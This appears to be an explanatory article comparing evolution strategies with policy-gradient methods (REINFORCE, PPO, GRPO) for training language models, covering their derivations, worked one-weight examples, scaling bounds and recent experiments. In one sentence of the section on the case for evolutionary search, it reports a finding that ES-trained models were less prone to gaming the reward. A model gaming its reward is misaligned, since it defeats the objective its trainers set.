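# Evolutionary search versus gradient-based training for optimising AI systems against a specified objective

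## How the two methods improve a model against a score

In one stage of training for many AI systems, a program or another model scores the system's outputs, and an algorithm changes the system to raise the scores. The score may be 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, the points won in a video game, or a prediction of how much people would like a reply. Two families of algorithm can make these changes. Gradient-based reinforcement learning (RL) samples outputs from the system, scores them, and uses calculus to make the high-scoring outputs more likely. Evolutionary search varies the system at random, scores the variants, and uses those scores to build the next version.

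Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are usually trained with reinforcement learning (RL), but since 2025 several research groups have used evolutionary search to train language models with billions of adjustable parameters. Researchers disagree about which method optimises better, and some think the choice of method matters less than the score being optimised.

### Basic terms

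A neural network computes its output from its input using a long list of numbers, its weights (or parameters), written θ. Training changes θ to raise a score called the objective, which RL researchers call the reward and evolutionary computation researchers call the fitness.

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability π(y | x) of a whole response y to a prompt x. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt make up the model's output distribution. Under greedy decoding, the model instead picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same response.

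Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outputs, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that gives two answers 50% of the time each has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and a model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, P, is from another, Q, as Σ P log(P/Q). The 90/10 model has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the 50/50 model. Swapping the two gives 0.51 nats because KL divergence depends on their order.

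Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaged over the test problems. It can rank models differently from plain accuracy, which is pass@1. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while a second solves every problem 30% of the time. The first has the higher pass@1, 50% against 30%. At k = 16, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores above 99%.

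The gradient of a function of many weights is a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how fast the function rises as that weight increases. A small step along the gradient raises the function more than a step of the same length in any other direction. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward sweep through the network, using intermediate values stored while the network computed its output.

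### The policy gradient

Backpropagation can find how each weight affects the probability of a response. It cannot pass through the random choice of tokens, or through a scoring program such as a game or a set of software tests. RL gets round this with an identity that Ronald Williams published in 1992 as part of an algorithm called REINFORCE. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, derives it in a few lines. For a fixed prompt x, the expected reward is the score R of each possible response, weighted by its probability:

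J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y)

Only the probabilities depend on the weights. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ,

∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because the possible responses are too many, and in this form it is not an average that sampling could estimate. The slope of a logarithm supplies the missing step: ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇ log π. Substituting gives

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) = E[R ∇ log π]

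where E stands for the average over responses that the model itself generates. Because RL calls a rule for choosing outputs a policy, this is the policy gradient. To estimate it, the training program samples some responses, finds by backpropagation the change of weights that would make each one more likely, multiplies that change by the response's score, and averages. The estimate is unbiased, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes: over many draws it averages out to the true gradient. The score enters only as a multiplier, so it needs no slope of its own.

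A gradient estimated from a single sampled response may be far off, and subtracting a baseline from the score reduces the variance of these estimates. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* why this doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and therefore E[∇ log π] = 0. This means that any number b can be subtracted from every score without changing the average gradient, as long as b does not depend on the sampled response. The difference, R − b, estimates the response's advantage. Training then makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely, even when all the raw scores are positive.

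### PPO and GRPO

Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so engineers prefer to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the model no longer matches the one that produced the batch, and further steps can overshoot badly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one. It then uses clipping to remove the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82, while the same procedure without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39.

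PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts the score still to come from each point in the text. Language-model trainers usually also penalise the KL divergence between the model and a frozen earlier copy, to keep the model from drifting too far.

A value model is typically about as large as the model it serves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed it in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them, and gives response i the advantage

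Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of the response receives this same advantage, and PPO's clipping applies as before. If two responses in a group of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the group provides no signal. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and kept a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04. According to Lambert, many later projects that train models to reason turn the penalty off entirely.

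### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) are the kind of evolutionary search that competes most directly with RL, because they too change the model's weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a simple version to language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Each step runs as follows:

1. Draw N lists of random numbers ε, each as long as the list of weights, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
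2. Add each list to the current weights after multiplying it by a small number σ, the perturbation scale. Run each perturbed model, θ + σεᵢ, on the training prompts and record its score Rᵢ.
3. Normalise the scores: zᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, across the N models.
4. Add the noise to the original weights in proportion to the normalised scores: θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ.

Each update moves the weights towards noise that scored above average and away from noise that scored below average. The main experiments used a population size N of only 30, with σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. Qiu and colleagues used greedy decoding so that any difference between two scores came from the weights, not from random token sampling. They stored only the random seeds, short numbers from which a computer can regenerate the noise exactly.

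As Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, step 3 uses the same formula as GRPO's advantage. GRPO uses it to compare responses that one model gave to one prompt, while ES uses it to compare whole models, each by a single total over many prompts. ES does not record which response or token earned the score.

The function that ES climbs is a smoothed version of the objective. If F(θ) is the score of the model with weights θ, then

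F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

is the average score of the models scattered around θ. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a blurred copy of the original. A peak much narrower than σ nearly disappears in the blur, while a broad hill keeps its shape. The gradient of the smoothed objective is

∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

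This is the policy gradient identity again, but the "output" is now a complete set of weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on θ. For that distribution, ∇ log π is ε/σ. Step 4 estimates the same average from samples, using normalised scores instead of raw ones and absorbing the factor 1/σ into α. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that some versions normalise by rank instead. This keeps one extreme score from dominating the step.

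Each ES step is an estimate of a gradient, made without backpropagation, so it is a mistake to describe ES as a method without gradients. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a post published alongside the Salimans paper, calls RL "guess and check" on actions and ES "guess and check" on parameters. ES needs only forward runs of the network, so it does not have to store the intermediate values that backpropagation requires, and the network may contain parts that cannot be differentiated.

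Evolution strategies (ES) get one score from each perturbed model, whereas backpropagation computes a slope for every weight. When an exact gradient is available, ES can be much slower. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on recognising handwritten digits, it was as much as 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. ES can compete in reinforcement learning because neither method has an exact gradient of the expected score there, and both must estimate it from samples.

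### One weight, worked by both methods

As an example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and can answer its only prompt with either A or B. It answers A with probability sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which rises from 0 to 1 as θ grows. Training starts at θ = 0, where this probability is 0.5. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the expected reward equals the probability of A. The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is its value, so the true gradient at the start is 0.25.

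For the policy gradient, the slope of log π at θ = 0 is 0.5 for answer A and −0.5 for answer B. Each sample contributes its score times its slope, which is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for A and 0 × (−0.5) = 0 for B. Each answer comes up half the time, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the scores changes the contributions to 0.5 × 0.5 for A and (−0.5) × (−0.5) for B. Both equal 0.25, so in this example the baseline removes all the variance.

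For ES, let σ = 0.1 and let the two noise values be +1 and −1, so that the perturbed weights are 0.1 and −0.1. (Salimans and colleagues also paired each noise list with its negative, to reduce scatter.) The perturbed models answer A with probabilities 0.525 and 0.475, and those are their expected scores. Leaving out the normalisation, the estimate is

(0.525 × 1 + 0.475 × (−1)) / (2 × 0.1) = 0.25

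The calculation did not use the slope of the sigmoid. With a learning rate of 1, either method moves θ to 0.25 and raises the probability of A to 0.56.

However, measuring 0.525 and 0.475 takes many sampled answers. With one sampled answer from each perturbed model, the ES estimate is 5, 0 or −5. It still averages 0.25, but it has the right sign in only 28% of draws and the wrong sign in 23%. Greedy decoding removes this variation because the model at 0.1 always answers A and the model at −0.1 always answers B, so the comparison is always right.

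Greedy decoding also changes what ES optimises. Once θ reaches 0.5, for example, both perturbed models answer A and score 1, so ES has no difference in score to guide further updates, even though a model that sampled its answers would still choose B 38% of the time. The policy gradient is still positive at that point and continues to push the probability of A towards 1. The effect may be less clear-cut in a real model, which has billions of weights and is trained on many prompts, but if RL samples its answers and ES decodes greedily, the two methods do not optimise exactly the same function.

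### ES compared with other evolutionary search

Most evolutionary methods depend on finding good candidates. A genetic algorithm keeps the best members of a population, alters or recombines them, and discards the rest. The earliest evolution strategies compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. Modern evolution strategies discard every perturbed model and keep only the weighted sum of the noise.

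In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that evolution strategies can keep improving a model even when almost none of its perturbed copies score better than it does. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that some copies should. The 2026 study trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. Partway through training, the share of perturbed copies that beat the current model fell to around zero, but the model kept improving.

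Suppose, as a made-up example, that moving a weight by δ changes the score from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.2δ − 3δ². Moves of +0.1 and −0.1 give 0.59 and 0.55, both below 0.6. Dividing the difference between these scores by the distance between the moves still gives the exact slope at δ = 0, which is 0.2, and a smaller move of +0.02 in the better direction raises the score to 0.603. The perturbations are large enough to show a clear difference between the directions, while the step that follows is small enough to improve the score. When Dailey and colleagues reduced σ so that some copies did beat the current model, training made less progress because the differences in score became too small to distinguish from the noise.

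Following only the best of the 30 perturbations, shortened to the length of a normal evolution strategies (ES) step, also improved the model, but less than the weighted sum did. The paper's analysis of a simplified, linear score gives a reason. With d weights and N perturbations, the weighted sum moves the weights an expected distance α along the true gradient and about α√(d/N) sideways, so a larger N reduces the sideways drift without reducing the progress. For 7 billion weights and N = 30, the sideways movement is still about 15,000 times the movement along the gradient. Such an ES step is an extremely noisy gradient estimate, and it can help only if the score is nearly flat in almost all of the sideways directions.

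Another branch of evolutionary search evolves text instead of model weights. The candidates are prompts, or programs such as GPU kernels (low-level routines that run on graphics chips), and a language model often writes the variations. The search keeps promising candidates and builds on them, much as a genetic algorithm does, to produce a better prompt or program. The two methods can also be combined. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded 156,000 such searches and trained language models on the records, which made the models better at proposing variations.

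### From Rechenberg to language models

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies (ES) from the early 1960s to solve numerical design problems. In 2001 Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier published CMA-ES, which adapts the shape of the noise to the problem and works very well when there are not too many numbers to tune. Natural evolution strategies, introduced in 2008, recast the search as gradient ascent on an average score, and in 2017 Salimans and colleagues scaled up that idea to train neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Those networks and their successors had at most a few million weights, and the search often used populations of 10,000 or more. Most researchers assumed that the method would fail on much larger networks. Policy-gradient methods meanwhile developed from REINFORCE to PPO, a variant of which was used to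 train the first ChatGPT, and then to GRPO. Qiu and colleagues later applied ES to models with billions of weights, using a population of 30, and subsequent variants made the method more efficient still by drawing the noise in a compressed, low-rank form.

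## The case for gradient-based training

The main argument for gradient-based training is that it extracts more information from each scored response. For a model with 7 billion weights, backpropagation yields 7 billion slopes, while evolution strategies (ES) with a population of 30 yield 30 scores.

Gradients also take little compute to calculate. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, notes that if a program consists of differentiable operations, finding all of its partial derivatives takes at most about four times as much computation as running it once. This limit does not depend on the number of variables.

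Reinforcement learning (RL) gets only part of this benefit because it cannot differentiate the score itself. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) describes policy-gradient methods as a hybrid that finds high-scoring outputs by trial and error, then uses exact derivatives to make those outputs more likely. ES uses trial and error for both steps.

Suppose a trainer has 200 prompts and enough compute for 30 responses to each. GRPO gives each of the 6,000 responses its own advantage, and backpropagation computes how to change the weights to make that response more or less likely. ES uses its 6,000 responses to test 30 perturbed models and keeps only each model's total reward. Whatever those totals are, its next step must be a combination of the 30 random directions it drew.

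### How closely an ES step follows the gradient

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A short step of fixed length raises the score in proportion to the cosine between the step and the gradient, so the cosine is a natural measure of how good an ES step is.

For a linear objective, which has the same slope everywhere, the cosine follows from the two distances that Dailey and colleagues derived. Before scaling by the learning rate, an ES step moves the weights about 1 along the gradient and about √(d/N) at right angles to it. The sideways part is long because the N random contributions only partly cancel, leaving about 1/√N in each of the other d − 1 directions.

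By Pythagoras, the whole step has a length of about √(1 + d/N), so

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + d/N) = √(N / (N + d))

With N = 30 and d = 7 billion, the cosine is about 0.000065, or an angle of 89.996 degrees. A cosine of 0.1 would take a population of about 71 million, and a cosine of 0.5 would take 2.3 billion.

Choosing the best perturbation instead of averaging does not help. *Hyper-ES* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2026) proves that even the best-aligned member of a random population becomes almost perpendicular to the gradient as the number of weights grows, unless the population grows exponentially with that number. For 30 perturbations of a 7-billion-weight model, the best cosine similarity to the gradient would typically be about 0.00003, less than half that of the weighted sum.

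The calculation also assumes exact scores. If random variation in the scores is as large as the variation caused by the slope, the useful part of the step shrinks by a factor of about 1.4 while the sideways part stays the same.

Repeating the step helps, but slowly. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the forward movement after T steps is T times as large as after one, while the sideways movement is a random walk and is only √T times as large. After 500 steps the model has still moved about 680 times as far sideways as forwards. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Dailey et al., 2026) cites measurements in which the drift of ES-trained language models matched the random-walk prediction to within a few percent.

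Gu and colleagues responded by using backpropagation to find the search directions. For models with 0.5 billion weights, they made ten GRPO runs of seven steps each, on different parts of the training data. They then used CMA-ES to tune 960 numbers that control how the ten resulting weight changes are combined in each layer. This beat ordinary GRPO by up to 1% with 10% fewer backpropagation steps. The gain is small, but the design supports the dimension argument, because evolutionary search worked well here after gradients had reduced the search from half a billion dimensions to 960.

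### How the cost grows with the number of weights

Mathematicians studied this problem long before anyone applied ES to language models. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), in the journal version of their 2011 paper, analysed a method much like ES with a single perturbation. It picks a random direction, measures how much a small move in that direction changes the function, and takes a step in proportion to that change. They proved that the method usually needs at most n times as many steps as gradient descent, where n is the number of variables.

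The factor n comes from the length of the estimate. With small trial moves, the estimate is almost correct on average, but its expected squared length can be about n times that of the true gradient. Most of the extra length is perpendicular to the true gradient. To avoid overshooting, the method must take steps about n times smaller, so it needs about n times as many. In Nesterov's test on a smooth function, ordinary gradient descent took 7,654 steps to reach the strictest accuracy, and random search took about 31,055 × n. The additional factor of four probably comes from a cautious step size.

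The main theorems assume that the function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate local optima, and that the method can measure its values exactly. The objective of a neural network is not convex. For smooth non-convex functions, Nesterov proved a weaker result about reaching a point where the gradient is small. The bound on the number of steps again grows in proportion to n.

These are upper bounds, so a cleverer method might do better. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, showed that in general it cannot. They considered convex problems in which each measurement depends on a random sample, such as a batch of data, and asked how many steps the best possible algorithm needs to get within ε of the optimum. Leaving out constants, the answers are:

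| What the algorithm learns from each random sample | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| The full gradient | 1/ε² |
| Function values at two points | d/ε² |
| Function values at m points, up to about d | d/(mε²) |
| One noisy function value | at least d²/ε² |

Two measurements are much better than one because sampling noise affects both and largely cancels when the algorithm subtracts one from the other. ES can get this benefit by scoring all its perturbed models on the same prompts. A larger population reduces the number of steps but not the total number of evaluations, which stays at about d/ε².

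Duchi and colleagues add that the choice depends on how much computation a gradient takes. If it took as much as d function evaluations, the two approaches would be equally efficient. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as four function evaluations, so gradient-based training has a strong advantage wherever gradients are available.

High dimension can also make ES follow the wrong gradient. A perturbation of scale σ has a length of about σ√d, which is 84 for σ = 0.001 and 7 billion weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) constructs a function for which the gap between the true gradient and the smoothed gradient that ES estimates grows in proportion to σ√d. Reducing σ closes the gap but makes comparisons noisier.

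All these bounds compare gradient-free search with an algorithm that receives the gradient of the objective or of a random sample of it. RL has to estimate its gradient from scored outputs, so the bounds do not show that RL is d times more efficient than ES.

### Searching over weights and searching over actions

Vemula and colleagues compared the two kinds of search directly. One method perturbs the weights, runs the resulting policy and records its total score. The other perturbs an action and uses the known derivatives of the policy to turn the result into a change of weights. Let d be the number of weights, p the number of values that make up an action, and H the horizon, meaning the number of actions in an episode. To bring the expected squared length of the gradient down to ε, the methods need at most on the order of:

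- d²/ε³ samples when searching over weights, or d²/ε² if the environment has little randomness
- p²H⁴/ε⁴ samples when searching over actions

The bound for searching over weights therefore grows with the square of the number of weights, d, and does not depend on the horizon, H. The bound for searching over actions grows with the square of the action's dimension, p, and the fourth power of H, but does not depend on d. As a rough guide, ignoring constants and the powers of ε, action search has the better bound when d is greater than pH². With 7 billion weights and p = 1, that holds for horizons of up to about 84,000 steps.

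The theorems assume a deterministic policy with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and an expected total cost that changes smoothly with the weights. They also assume that the total cost stays within a fixed limit however long the episode lasts, which is why H drops out of the first bound. A language model chooses among discrete tokens, so the result carries over only by analogy. Both formulas are upper bounds on the number of samples required, so either method may need fewer. The weight-space method also benefits from paired measurements, which the action-space method lacks because a random environment may never return to the same state.

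The paper's experiments followed the predicted pattern. In one, a network with 21,840 weights had to identify handwritten digits, and was told only whether each guess was right (+1) or wrong (−1). REINFORCE, which explores over actions, outperformed Augmented Random Search, which perturbs weights. In a linear prediction task, adding inputs, and therefore weights, slowed random search but not REINFORCE. On two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, whose policies had at most about a hundred weights, action search did better over short horizons, but weight search did clearly better as the horizon grew. These results support gradient-based training for large models with short tasks, and ES for small models with long ones. A large language model working on a long task has one feature that favours each method.

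### Credit assignment

The horizon matters because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions affected the score. If a 2,000-token response receives a single score at the end, most of the tokens may have had little effect on it.

A learned critic, such as PPO's value model, can help assign credit to individual steps. In the simplest version, a step's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction of the final score. Suppose a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, so the critic first predicts a score of 0.25. Three good steps raise the prediction to 0.7, an arithmetic slip lowers it to 0.2, and the final answer is wrong and scores 0. The good steps together get an advantage of +0.45, the slip gets −0.5, and the rest of the response gets −0.2. Training then makes the good steps more likely and the slip less likely, even though the response failed. If a program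 or another model can check individual steps, scoring each step separately has a similar effect.

GRPO has no critic, so when other responses in the group succeed, every token in a failed response gets the same negative advantage, including tokens in its correct steps. Those steps will also appear in successful responses, where GRPO makes them more likely, so these errors tend to average out over many samples. Longer responses usually need more samples because they contain more irrelevant tokens. GRPO therefore loses some of the benefit that gradient-based training could have over ES.

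It is less clear how much is lost in practice by training without a critic. A critic takes up memory and credits the wrong steps if its predictions are poor. Qiu and colleagues argue that assigning credit to individual tokens is difficult in language-model training and possibly unhelpful, and they see it as a strength of ES that it needs only one score per response. However, GRPO assigns credit more finely than ES even without a critic. ES scores each perturbation by its total reward, so one that helps with algebra and harms geometry by the same amount gets the same score as one that does nothing.

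### The assumption behind the dimension argument

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and ES to train two models, of about 1 and 1.5 billion weights, on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, with 200 examples from each. GRPO reached a higher peak accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, but in six of those its lead was between 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points. In the seventh, the smaller model on the number puzzle Countdown, GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%. These results favour GRPO, but by far less than the cosine or the worst-case bounds would suggest. If the computation ES needs grew in proportion to the number of weights, a population of 30 should achieve almost nothing on a model with a billion of them.

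The dimension argument assumes that nearly all directions in weight space matter to the score. Duchi and colleagues built this assumption into the hardest problems they used to prove the limit for paired measurements. In those problems, every weight has a slope of the same size, and the algorithm must find the sign of each slope.

Inferring harm from the cosine calculation requires the same assumption, because sideways movement does harm only where the objective curves downwards. In Dailey and colleagues' model of a curved objective, sideways movement in one ES step reduces the objective by an expected (α²/2N) × C, where C is the total downward curvature over all directions. C grows in proportion to the number of weights if every direction curves equally. But if only a thousand directions curve, the other billions add nothing to C, even though the cosine is still 0.000065.

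Salimans and colleagues had made a similar point in 2017 with a linear model that predicts a number from a list of inputs. Giving the model a second copy of every input doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder. Raising the weight on one copy and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so half of the directions in weight space have no effect on the score.

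## The case for evolutionary search

Advocates of evolution strategies (ES) accept that an ES step moves almost entirely in useless directions. They argue that this movement does little harm, and that reinforcement learning (RL) has its own error, which grows with the length of the response.

Salimans and colleagues made this case in 2017 for games and simulated robots. ES needs no value model, copes with scores that arrive only at the end of a long episode, and runs well on many machines at once. Qiu and colleagues extended the case to language models, where they found ES more sample-efficient than RL, more consistent between runs and less prone to gaming the reward. ES also needed less tuning. They used one group of settings for all seven models in their main comparison, while each RL experiment required its own search for settings. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, in *Evolution Strategies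 at the Hyperscale*, add that ES can train networks that backpropagation handles badly, such as those that compute only with integers. Ba and colleagues also credit ES with preserving a broader range of correct answers.

### Why long responses make policy gradients noisy

Because token probabilities multiply, the slope of log π is a sum with one term per token:

∇ log π(y | x) = Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

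The policy gradient multiplies this sum by a single score. The terms have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so the variance of the sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, T. ES draws its noise once, before the response begins, so the variance of its corresponding term, ε/σ, does not depend on T.

Suppose the one-weight model from the first section writes T letters instead of one, each A or B with probability 0.5. The score is 1 if the last letter is A and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is 0.5. In every sample, the last letter contributes 0.25 to the gradient estimate, which is the correct gradient. Each earlier letter adds or subtracts 0.25 at random, so the estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.25√(T − 1). For 2,000 letters that is 11.2, about 45 times the gradient, and averaging about 2,000 samples reduces the error to the size of the gradient. ES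 with greedy decoding and noise of ±0.1 compares a model that writes only As with one that writes only Bs, so it finds the right direction from two responses of any length.

A good critic would remove this noise, because its prediction would stay at 0.5 until the last letter, but GRPO has no critic. The variance also grows more slowly when the model is confident, and much of ordinary text is predictable. In this example, an even choice between A and B adds 0.25 to the variance of the sum, while a 99/1 choice adds 0.01.

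The larger difficulty is that the example has only one weight. The variance of the ES estimate grows with the number of weights, and a language model has far more weights than a response has tokens. The argument from long responses can favour ES only if most directions in weight space have little effect on the objective.

Qiu and colleagues found that ES varied less between runs than GRPO when they trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer concisely. Over four runs per setting, the standard deviation of the reward was 0.004 and 0.008 for two ES settings, and between 0.038 and 0.062 for four GRPO settings. However, the answers were short, so this experiment does not test whether the advantage of ES grows with answer length.

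### Smoothing a jagged objective

Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves a response unchanged. Occasionally it flips an early token, which changes the rest of the response and makes a right answer wrong. The score therefore changes in steps, which are at least 0.02 if the score is the share of 50 problems solved. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so even computing it exactly would not help. ES instead compares scores across a neighbourhood of weight settings, which averages out the small steps.

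Dailey and colleagues observed this jaggedness directly. They moved Qwen 2.5 7B along a random direction, up to 2σ each way, and recorded its accuracy on Sudoku. Much of the variation occurred over distances far smaller than a normal perturbation. Their analysis treats it as measurement noise of size s, which leads to a best perturbation scale of

σ* = (2s² / Σλᵢ²)^(1/4)

where λᵢ is the curvature of the objective in direction i. Jaggedness limits how small σ can usefully be, and curvature limits how large. In training runs of 300 steps, performance did fall off at both ends of the range.

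Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES outperformed RL in their experiments because it smooths the objective directly in weight space. Sampling tokens also smooths the objective, since it makes the model's expected score change continuously with the weights. But they argue that the objective may still be rough in weight space, especially for large models with low entropy. They present this explanation as a hypothesis and acknowledge that it still lacks direct evidence.

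### How 30 worse copies can produce a better model

The loss from sideways movement is easiest to see in the runs where the model kept improving although almost no perturbed copy beat it. Suppose the current model scores 0.60. With σ = 0.001, the downward curvature of the objective lowers every copy's score by 0.20. Each copy also gains or loses 0.05, depending on whether its noise points up or down the slope. The copies score 0.45 or 0.35, all well below 0.60. Normalisation subtracts their average, 0.40, which removes the shared loss and leaves +0.05 for uphill noise and −0.05 for downhill noise, so copies with uphill noise still rank higher.

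This works only if all the copies lose about the same amount to curvature. High dimension helps because random perturbations of 7 billion weights differ in length by less than 0.001%. If the curvature is spread over enough directions, the copies' losses to curvature are nearly equal as well.

The update loses much less from curvature than the copies did, because this loss grows with the square of the distance moved. With α = 0.0005 and N = 30, the sideways part of the step is about 11 times shorter than a perturbation, so its loss is about 120 times smaller, or 0.0017. The step moves half as far along the gradient as a typical perturbation, so it gains half of 0.05, or 0.025. The new model scores about 0.623, although no copy scored above 0.45.

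In this example, sideways movement reduces the gain from each step by 0.05/N, where N is the number of perturbations. With two perturbations, the reduction would cancel the whole gain of 0.025. With eight, it falls to 0.006, and increasing the population from 30 to infinity would lower it by only 0.0017. The population has to be large enough to keep this reduction small, which may take far fewer perturbations than estimating the gradient accurately.

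Dailey and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. They took checkpoints from the Sudoku and Countdown runs and tried the same 300 directions at nine perturbation scales, from 0.0001 to 0.002. Directions that did relatively well at one scale mostly did relatively well at the others, even where every copy was worse than the original. The correlation weakened as the scales moved apart. They also measured how much a single ES step improved the Sudoku model at different population sizes. As the population grew, the average improvement rose and then levelled off at around 30 perturbations, while the step kept getting shorter. The paradox also appeared in an image classifier with 60,000 weights that started from random values, so it does not depend on pretraining or language.

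Cognizant, whose laboratory ran these experiments, argues in *How Evolution Strategies Can Train Better AI Models from Worse Candidates* (2026) that a researcher who tracked only how often the search found a better copy might conclude that it was failing while the model was improving. The company adds that methods that keep only the best candidates may throw away useful information.

Gu and colleagues call direct ES "ineffective and unstable" for large language models because random perturbations are almost perpendicular to the gradient. Dailey and colleagues agree that the perturbations are almost perpendicular, but that does not determine how much the sideways movement harms performance.

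### Do only a few directions matter?

The toy case assumes that the total curvature is modest, so in a model with billions of weights most directions must be nearly flat. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that only a few directions curve strongly and that their number does not grow in proportion to the size of the model. The idea has a precedent in gradient-based training. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that training a much smaller set of variables, mapped into the full set of weights, worked as well for common pretrained models as training all the weights.

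To test their proposal, Liang and colleagues perturbed Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They used three tasks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), ARC-C (science questions) and WinoGrande (common-sense questions about what a word refers to). For each model and task, they scored 240 perturbed copies and calculated how much the best of N copies would improve on the original. The improvement levelled off at about 30 to 40 copies, and larger models did not need more.

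The levelling off is weak evidence, because the best of N random draws also levels off in any number of dimensions. For a normal distribution, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 is 2.04 and the best of 50 is 2.25. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this. The result across model sizes is more informative. If curvature were spread evenly over all the weights, perturbations at a fixed σ would reduce performance 14 times as much in a model with 7 billion weights as in one with 0.5 billion, but they found no such collapse.

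The paper does not measure the curvatures themselves, so the claim that only a few directions matter remains a conjecture. It also does not claim that larger models have fewer dimensions that matter. Cognizant's *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a post about the same work, goes further and describes the research as showing that larger models have a lower effective curvature dimension.

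The paradox implies a minimum number of curved directions, but no maximum. By Dailey and colleagues' formulas, the average copy can score three standard deviations below the current model only if at least 18 equally curved directions contribute. By the end of their Sudoku run, the copies scored several standard deviations below the model, which rules out an objective that curves in only two or three directions.

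If many directions are nearly flat, drift along them should eventually do harm. Liang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 100 GSM8K problems and saw the reward rise and then fall under both ES and GRPO. They reproduced the pattern for ES in a simulated objective with 128 directions, 16 of them 20 times as curved as the rest. ES first made progress along the more curved directions, then noise built up along the flatter ones. A larger population reduced the decline. The simulation shows that uneven curvature can cause such a decline, though the decline in a real model could have other causes.

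To find the directions that matter, Ba and colleagues took ES-trained models and reset the weights that had changed least to their original values. Accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable until they had undone most of the changes. In three of their four models, 92% to 93% of the changed weights had moved by no more than 0.0015. This shows that much of the movement was unnecessary. But 7% of 7 billion weights is still about 490 million, so this result alone does not explain why 30 perturbations are enough.

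### Good models close to the pretrained one

Another explanation is that good solutions are common near the starting point. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to pretrained models and looked for copies that had become better at a particular task. These improved copies were extremely rare around small models but common around large, well-pretrained ones. Choosing the best copies and combining their answers by vote was competitive with PPO, GRPO and ES, without any step-by-step training.

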